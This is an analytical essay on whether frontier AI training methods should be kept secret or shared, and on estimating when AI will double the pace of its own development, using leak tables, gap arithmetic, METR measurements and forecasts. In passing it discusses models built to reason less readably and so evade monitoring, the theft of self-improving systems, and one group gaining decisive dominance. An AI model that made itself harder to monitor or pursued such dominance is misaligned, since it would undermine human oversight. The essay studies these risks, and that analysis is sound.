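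In his reply to the letter, Amodei concedes that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models to settle such questions. The same reasoning applies to training methods, except that a government can't test a method for danger as easily as a finished model.

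The economic objection is that a company would have less reason to spend billions on new methods if competitors could use them immediately for free. Developers keep models closed largely to recover the cost of building them. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned in extreme terms that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants public money to fill part of that gap. He proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and publish their work. He models it on the early internet, which grew quickly because anyone could build on its open protocols without permission. The comparison is limited because a frontier training run costs billions, while putting up a website cost very little. He accepts that the commons would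 never match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that scarcity would push it toward new designs. Epoch AI considered whether scarcity could help Chinese developers in the same way, and thought the resulting innovations probably wouldn't make up for a large compute gap.

### If the secrets leak anyway

A more pessimistic argument is that restriction doesn't work. Engineers change jobs and talk to friends, and competitors can learn what to try from a working product. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives rough guesses of how much know-how would leak to covert projects under three arrangements, made by people who admit they aren't security experts. The last column below applies those guesses to a year in which methods become 3x more efficient, treating the leaked share as a share of progress on a logarithmic scale.

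| Arrangement | What may leave the research site | Share that leaks | Efficiency gain a covert project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% | 2.1x |
| Filtered transparency | Weights, approved reports and the researchers themselves | 47% | 1.7x |
| Algorithmic security | Weights only | 14% | 1.2x |

Compared with publishing nearly everything, filtering reduces the covert project's effective compute by about a fifth after one year, and algorithmic security reduces it by over 40%. But algorithmic security would require researchers to live on site and tell no one outside about their work. Few would agree to that, and some of the best would probably leave.

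Restriction can also encourage rivals to do their own research. The Los Angeles Times reports that American-led limits on technology have spurred China's efforts to develop its own know-how. A rival that invents its own methods no longer depends on leaks, although it would have to use compute on experiments it could otherwise have skipped.

Even so, denying a rival a fifth of its effective compute might be worthwhile if the measure imposes little burden, and companies already keep their methods quiet for commercial reasons. The argument that restriction is futile is a good one against confining researchers or passing a sweeping law. But it is not a reason to publish a secret that would otherwise take months to leak, unless Kokotajlo is right that the rival state will learn it anyway and only the public will be left out.

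The futility argument is also hard to reconcile with the fear of concentrated power. If methods leak within a few months, secrecy alone can't keep one company far ahead for long. Opponents of restriction can hold both views if AI is speeding up research so much that a method is obsolete by the time it leaks. But then a few months' delay would also be very valuable to anyone trying to keep know-how from a rival.

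### Publishing the methods under an agreement

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes the fullest case for spreading know-how, but its case depends on an agreement that doesn't exist. Under that agreement, the United States and China would jointly limit the pace of AI development and monitor each other's data centres. Model weights would stay inside guarded sites, which could send out only about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a training program of tens of thousands of lines could be sent out in a few seconds. The weights of a model as large as Kimi K3, stored at one byte each, would take 32 days even if nobody else used the connection. The limit would therefore let methods spread while making the theft of a model slow and conspicuous.

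Under such an agreement, publication would also reduce the incentive to take risks. Many researchers think today's models are safer because they reason largely in readable text. Each company still has a reason to study designs that reason less readably, because a competitor might develop them first. If every method were published as soon as it was developed, a company that made its models harder to monitor would gain no lasting advantage. Without the agreement, publication would give every competitor better methods and leave them free to race.

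Advocates of openness disagree about how it would affect the pace of AI. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the July letter by saying that open models accelerate innovation. The AI Futures Project hopes that compulsory sharing would make companies less eager to search for new methods. Both could be right, because trailing developers could use published methods in their next training run, while companies would take longer to cut their research budgets. Publication would then speed AI up at first and slow it down later, which is the wrong order for anyone who thinks the next year or two will be the most dangerous.

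## Why might the time before AI speeds up its own development matter?

Whether the next year or two will be the most dangerous depends partly on how soon AI systems substantially speed up their own development. If that happens soon, a training method that a company hides or leaks today may still matter when the speed-up begins, but if it is ten years away, rivals will have found or replaced the method well before then.

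### What counts as a substantial speed-up

Researchers often call this process recursive self-improvement, but disagree about what the term covers. METR (2026) found that some writers apply it to any help a model gives in building the next one. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Self-improvement in the loosest sense began some time ago, but the stricter kinds may never happen.

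Faster coding, faster research and faster growth in capability are different things. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Research involves more than coding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes a ladder that runs from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a whole research effort. A company whose AI writes all the code may still have to wait for people to decide what to try.

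Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If coding takes a share p of researchers' time and AI makes it k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If coding takes up half of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Capability growth speeds up even less, because much of it comes from adding chips. Methods improve 3x a year and training compute grows 4.1x, so methods supply about 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If methods then improve 1.8 times as fast, effective compute grows about 1.4 times as fast, and capability growth might speed up by a similar amount.

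*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two other thresholds. The first is reached when AI agents have automated most research and engineering, meaning that a company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The second is more dangerous and may never be reached. It requires agents that can quickly, perhaps within a year, gain the ability to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to gain that ability with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training.

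Growth in capability matters most for decisions about know-how because it determines how far behind a follower falls. A workable definition is that the window ends when help from AI makes a leading developer's models improve at least twice as fast as before. The twofold threshold is only a convention, but a 20% speed-up probably wouldn't change anyone's policy.

### How the loop works

The loop begins when a developer's models take over part of its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early stages at that company. Until 2025, its staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots. Since then, agents have written and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. With this help, researchers find better methods sooner. Better methods make the next model more capable and let the same chips run more copies of it. The company then uses the new model for research, and the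 cycle repeats.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

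Whether the loop gets stronger or weaker with each turn depends on the returns to research effort, r. This is roughly the number of times methods double in efficiency when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the effective number of researchers, and suppose that progress at any moment is proportional to their number. If the first doubling takes eight months, later ones take the following number of months:

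| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.8 |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 27 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity in finite time. Any real system would reach some limit first.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a value of about 1, because methods and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. At exactly 1, progress after full automation would be fast but steady. A fairly small difference in r therefore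 determines whether progress would keep accelerating.

The same paper calculates that, before full automation, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research 15% more productive. It puts the recent figure at about 9%. But a loop that can't sustain itself might still double the pace of progress for a year, which would be enough to end the window.

### What could make it fade

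Experiments need compute, and a larger AI workforce would have to share the same chips. Henry Josephson, in a guest essay for Epoch AI, thinks a lot depends on whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. If they do, AI systems can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If each idea needs a test near frontier scale, methods can't improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grew with scale suggests that at least some important ideas can look much less useful in small tests than they are. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out a purely software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow along with training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

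Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers can partly replace this text with problems whose answers a program can check. This works well for coding and mathematics, but checking an answer in biology may require a slow laboratory experiment. Training also takes time, regardless of the number of researchers.

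Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects large organisations to waste much of the extra effort. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It clears the low branches quickly, and then returns diminish.

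Evidence may not settle in advance how fast AI will progress. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect slow progress can treat each newly automated task as unusually easy, while those who expect fast progress can treat each remaining obstacle as temporary.

### How a short lag becomes a long one

Suppose a follower is L months behind when the leader reaches the threshold, and the leader's progress then becomes s times as fast. The follower carries on at the old pace and reaches the threshold L months later. By then the leader is ahead by:

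gap = s × L

The gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace. If the follower's lag (L) is four months and progress becomes five times faster (s = 5), the gap is 20 months. If a leak had reduced the lag to three months, the gap would be only 15, so each month cut from the lag shrinks the gap by five months. The three months or so of lag that secrecy might preserve against a close rival would therefore add about 15 months to the gap.

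On the calendar, the follower is only four months behind. If it also speeds up fivefold when it reaches the threshold, both developers move at the same pace and the gap stays at 20 months of progress at the earlier pace. Kokotajlo (2019) had argued that a lead of about four months to three years could be enough for one group to dominate the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he admitted that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the developers to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point the same number of seconds after the first.

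The size of a lead matters more in a direct contest, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. This assumes that faster AI development improves useful abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a narrower version in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms while its other abilities improve slowly. A 20-month lead of that kind might bring little power.

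A four-month lead gives the leader 20 months' worth of safety research only if AI speeds up that research as much as it speeds up AI development. If the research depends on people reading and thinking, the leader gets four months' worth.

The speed-up would probably build gradually. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a scenario in which the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The follower starts six months behind. By the end, the leader is moving fast enough to cover that original gap in about five days.

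In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stopped at the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. With diffusion set to zero, the same equations give about 20 months, so stopping all diffusion would gain the leader roughly eight months. The numbers are illustrative, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress only because of how Gan calibrated the model. Compute also has a large effect, as a follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months.

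The simple example can also mislead about what happens after the follower reaches the threshold. If the follower's smaller supply of chips allows only a threefold speed-up, the gap grows by another two months of progress every month, even if the follower knows all the leader's methods. If the speed-up is temporary, the gap shrinks again. For example, if each developer gets a fivefold speed-up for just two months and then returns to the old pace, the gap peaks at 12 months and falls back to four by the time the follower's speed-up ends.

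### When a secret is worth keeping

The length of the window matters because secrets lose their value over time. Suppose keeping a method secret puts a follower three months further behind today, and this delay halves every six months as the follower makes its own discoveries. If the leader reaches the threshold in six months, a month and a half of the delay remains, and a fivefold speed-up makes that equivalent to seven and a half months of progress at the earlier pace. If the threshold is three years away, less than two days remain, equivalent to about a week. The six-month half-life is invented, but this kind of decay is why Bostrom thought early openness would do little harm if the critical stage was far off.

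A company can't wait until the last moment to improve its security. Clymer and colleagues call the arrival of strong automated research a "natural deadline" for safety and security measures, and they expect most of these measures to take more than two years to prepare. Theft also becomes more dangerous at that point, because a stolen system could keep improving and thieves could use it in place of a skilled workforce.

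Leaks during the speed-up can do more damage than earlier ones. If a share d of the leader's extra progress reaches the follower immediately, the gap when the follower reaches the threshold is:

s × L / (1 + d(s − 1))

With the same numbers as before, leaking a quarter of the extra progress halves the gap to ten months. In his review, Kokotajlo considers a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, which also help the follower. At d = 0.9 the gap is only 4.3 months, and the follower reaches the threshold less than a month after the leader.

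### Using the leader's own model

The example assumes that the follower has to build its own research model before it can speed up. Some sceptics think it could pay to use the leader's instead. The leader might spend heavily on three generations of models, each helping to build the next, and a follower could then rent the third and use it to start work on a fourth.

Suppose the leader puts its model on sale R months after reaching the threshold, where R is no more than L, and the follower gets the full speed-up from that day. The gap then settles at L + (s − 1) × R:

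| Months before release | Final gap, in months of old progress | Final lag on the calendar, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 |

If the leader released the model immediately, the gap wouldn't grow at all. The follower still wouldn't get ahead, because renting the model wouldn't reveal how the leader built it, and the follower might be able to afford far fewer copies. To overtake the leader, it would need another advantage, such as more compute or better ideas.

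The leader could forbid customers to use its model to train competing models, but this ban would be hard to enforce. It would be safer to use the best models only internally and sell weaker or more specialised ones. Toner and colleagues report that companies already often use new models internally before releasing them, and they think the gap between internal and public models may grow if research accelerates.

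In the example, keeping the model internal for four months restores the full 20-month gap. Keeping it internal longer doesn't widen the gap further, because by then the follower has a comparable model. While the model stays internal, the leader loses revenue, and the public can't see the most capable systems just as they begin to change quickly.

### Rediscovering what the leader withholds

AI might also help followers work out the missing methods. A follower's models may be weaker than the leader's, but they can propose and test changes to a training program day and night. If secrecy accounts for three of the four months of lag, and AI lets the follower rediscover the methods twice as fast, the lag falls to 2.5 months and the later gap to 12.5. If rediscovery took only a few days, the lag would be about one month and the gap about five, almost the same as if the leader had published everything.

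Little evidence bears directly on this question. The closest is a METR test, reported by The Decoder, that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% gain took 16 hours of work, and contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models, with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, but made only small contributions.

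Those models were looking for gains that skilled people had missed. Rediscovering a rival's method should be easier, especially when a product shows that it works, and newer models may do better. But the follower would still have to run many failed experiments, and it has fewer chips than the leader to run them on. AI would probably first rediscover methods that can be shown to work on small models. Methods that developers can test only at great expense would stay secret longer.

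### A last chance to share

Anyone who fears an unchecked leader more than a careless follower could use the same arithmetic to argue for publishing training methods before the threshold. If doing so cut the follower's lag from four months to one, the later gap would fall from 20 months to five. Publishing them afterwards would help less, because the leader would have moved far ahead by the time the follower had used them in a training run. On this view, the period before the threshold is the last good opportunity to spread capability before someone's lead becomes permanent.

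Some researchers who warn about rapid self-improvement accept part of this reasoning. Chan and colleagues say that diffusion could help preserve checks on power. Clymer and colleagues agree that proliferation might reduce the concentration of power, but they favour caution until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

It is less clear whether a lead would become permanent, or whether sharing methods would prevent that. RAND has modelled how economic feedback could turn a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival, through gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that 82 of 4,000 simulation runs ended in permanent economic dominance through gradual accumulation alone, overwhelmingly because the leader had built up a hardware advantage. The median time to a decisive advantage was about 14.5 years by that route and about ten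 years after an intelligence explosion, though it took only three years in some explosion runs. If these simulations are a good guide, a follower has years to respond and needs chips more than training methods.

A follower that does the s × L calculation would see that its four-month deficit is about to grow to 20 months. It would then have a strong reason to steal the leader's methods or cut corners on safety before that happens. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might even take or threaten pre-emptive action. Sharing the methods would relieve some of that pressure, but it would also bring several developers to the threshold at almost the same time, and in the 2013 race model, risk is highest when capable teams are close together.

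A leader could try to keep both options open by withholding its methods and publishing them shortly before the threshold. This only works if someone recognises that the threshold is near. The leader's own staff would probably notice first, and they would have the least reason to give up the lead.

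## How could the length of that window be estimated?

Outsiders can estimate how near the threshold is before a company's staff tell them. They can extend trends in what models can do, study measurements from inside the companies, watch AI systems attempt research, model the feedback loop or ask forecasters. However, these methods often concern different events. The window closes when help from AI doubles the pace of a leading developer's progress, but most forecasts are about AI that could replace a company's researchers altogether, which could come much later.

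### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and hacking. The average time of those who succeed usually becomes the task's length, t. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

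chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

H is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals H, the chance is 50%.

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Four months is another common figure, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach H₁ is:

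W = d × log₂(H₁/H₀)

METR tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a work-month (167 hours) and about seven times to reach a work-year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Months from March 2026 to a work-month | Months from March 2026 to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 (January 2027) | 20 (November 2027) |
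| 4 months | 14 (about May 2027) | 28 (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 (March 2028) | 49 (April 2030) |

The dates span more than three years, and nobody knows which column to use. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to use horizons to predict when a company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They found it unclear what horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

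The starting point is uncertain too, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at four months per doubling.

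Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. A trend that includes horizons under half an hour may therefore exaggerate progress. However, the four-month doubling time seems to hold for longer horizons alone. METR's 2025 paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, and Mythos Preview, which came out a year later, reached at least 16 hours, which is just over three doublings in twelve months.

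A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real research. They are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and the people METR pays know no more about the project than a new employee would. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work. He says the gap is growing.

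OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a follow-up to a September post of the same name, estimates that from March to October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to the midpoints of those ranges gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. At that pace, OpenAI's agents would reach a horizon of one work-month around May 2029, two years later than an estimate based on METR's tasks and a four-month doubling time.

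The same fit puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, but they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The slower trend may matter more if researchers need to trust an agent before they hand over a job.

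### What developers report about their own research

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its research its AI models do. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The forecast depends heavily on which curve is used to extend this trend. A straight line from 1% through 26% reaches 90% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, the usual pattern when a new technology spreads, reaches 90% around February 2027. Neither date shows how fast the company's models will be improving by then.

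OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. A month later, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone, so human direction seems to matter a lot.

Companies also report how much their researchers use AI. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that OpenAI's median researcher used almost no AI in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October the median was $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

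Median spending rose about fourfold in two months, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Researchers may be running agents on ideas they wouldn't previously have thought worth testing, or running ten attempts to get one good answer. Rising use shows that researchers find the agents helpful, but not that the next model will arrive sooner. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers are better evidence of the agents' value than spending is, but they are still opinions.

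### Measuring the speed-up itself

The most direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and work out how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic's safety policy uses such a test. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the test is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

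Her main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results:

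- Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR thought the true acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.
- It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution is:

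s = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

By this estimate, Anthropic was most of the way to the twofold threshold in October 2026. Combining METR's plausible range with the same 80% share gives 1.24x to 2.6x, so the window could already have closed or could stay open for some time.

Several things suggest that 1.7x is too high an estimate of AI's contribution. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on which models METR counts. Its overall acceleration of 1.9x is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's earlier technical report on Haiku 5.5 because METR includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including every developer's models gives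 1.4x. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution is 1.3x.

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can check the result, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that revealing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster. Keeping know-how secret therefore makes it harder for the public to estimate how long the window will last, and people need that estimate to decide whether secrecy is worthwhile.

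Even with access, the threshold may be hard to recognise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published that judgment almost four months later.

### Productivity surveys and tests of research judgment

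Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than 1.7x. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it.

METR considers such answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. People may compare their day with an imaginary one in which they do all the same tasks by hand, including many they wouldn't have bothered to do.

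The two figures could still both be right. If methods supply about 44% of progress and compute the rest, speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires methods to improve about 2.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, speeding up two-thirds of research work by 12x would have that effect. The remaining third, which AI hasn't sped up in this example, would then take up most of researchers' time.

Judgment may be a large part of that remaining third. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, and Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

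OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An average over such different tasks can rise quickly while performance on the hardest part of research barely changes. But an agent without good judgment could still double a company's pace if people supplied the judgment and the agent did nearly everything else.

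Trials like these help identify what still holds AI back. They don't give a date, because nobody knows how quickly the weak areas will improve or how much a company could achieve by working around them.

### What economic models can tell us

Economic models try to work out whether the loop will keep strengthening. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds up two effects of better methods. They change how easy it is to find further improvements, and they make models more capable, which gives the company better research assistants. Progress accelerates without any outside help if:

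a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when methods get 1% better, leaving aside any help from AI. The number b is the percentage change in that rate when models get 1% more capable, and c is the percentage change in model capability when methods get 1% better. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 1, a + bc is 0.9 and the acceleration dies away. If b rises to 0.6, a + bc is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself.

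The first term alone is too small in every industry the paper discusses, from agriculture to semiconductors, because good ideas get harder to find. The paper cites Eth and Davidson (2025) among the studies that found the same for software and AI. The outcome therefore depends on how useful AI is as a researcher.

The gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index is the least certain number in the model. The loop needs a gain of 15% per point to sustain itself, and the recent gain is 9%. At 14 points a year, 15% compounds to 7x research productivity a year and 9% to 3.3x. But the 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and the gain per point has been rising. Two of the economists say in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also want companies to publish more data, such as the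 share of technical advances that AI produces.

The models differ most on compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing power for experiments. The table shows the result in a simple model if a company gets ten times as much research labour but no more compute, and both inputs start with equal weight.

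| σ | Meaning | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Labour can fully replace compute | 5.5x |
| 1 | Labour can partly replace compute | 3.2x |
| 0.5 | Labour is a poor replacement | 1.8x |
| 0 | Labour can't replace compute at all | 1.0x |

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate was that labour can easily replace compute. When they allowed for important experiments growing with frontier models, they got an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about zero, which means labour can hardly replace compute at all. The same data therefore supported both an intelligence explosion and almost no acceleration, depending on an assumption about experiments that outsiders can't check.

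Human time could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Models that are cheaper to run let a company use more copies on the tasks AI can already do, but only more capable models reduce the share that people still have to do. Efficiency gains alone would therefore eventually run into a shortage of human time.

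METR saw no evidence that methods, compute or data would be a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months. This counts somewhat against the pessimistic estimate, at least in the short run. But METR wasn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during its investigation.

The main limitation of these models for estimating the window is that they address whether acceleration would continue, not when it would reach a given speed.

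### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed the most. In August 2026 its most bullish forecaster, Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best researchers without AI. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x by November.

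They extended several trends to get a date for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Improvement in AI's research judgment, or "taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extra research productivity per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

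The agreement between these dates counts for less because several of the methods rely on the same few measurements from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, most of the dates would be too early. METR published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The newsletter writer thezvi was more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He had argued earlier, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that anyone shocked by METR's report should have changed their mind sooner, because the companies had been saying much the same thing.

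Larger panels expect powerful AI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI among experts and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record, assuming it arrives before 2100. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032. Both forecasts predate METR's report and concern AI that can do a very wide range of human work, which might come years after the pace of AI research doubles. So someone could accept the 2050 date and still think the window will close in 2027.

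### Putting the estimates together

The direct measurements deserve the most weight, since they concern the same quantity as the threshold. If AI currently makes progress s times as fast, and the extra speed (s − 1) doubles every d months, a twofold speed-up will take:

W = d × log₂(1 / (s − 1))

We have only rough evidence about d. One version of the AI Futures calculation assumes that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. On those figures, the extra speed would have doubled about every three months. That may be an unusually fast period, so the table, which counts from October 2026, also includes slower rates.

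| AI's contribution in October 2026 | Doubling every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24x (METR's low end) | 6 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 1.3x (all developers' models) | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.7x (METR's central estimate) | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2.6x (METR's high end) | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |

Time horizons give a broadly similar range if the threshold is about a work-month. A work-year is probably too high a threshold. METR estimated that AI was already providing most of a twofold speed-up in October, when METR's time horizon would have been only about 54 hours if it had kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in March. OpenAI's own tasks suggest a later date for a work-month, around 2029, but Anthropic's experience suggests that its models didn't need to handle such long tasks alone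 to be useful.

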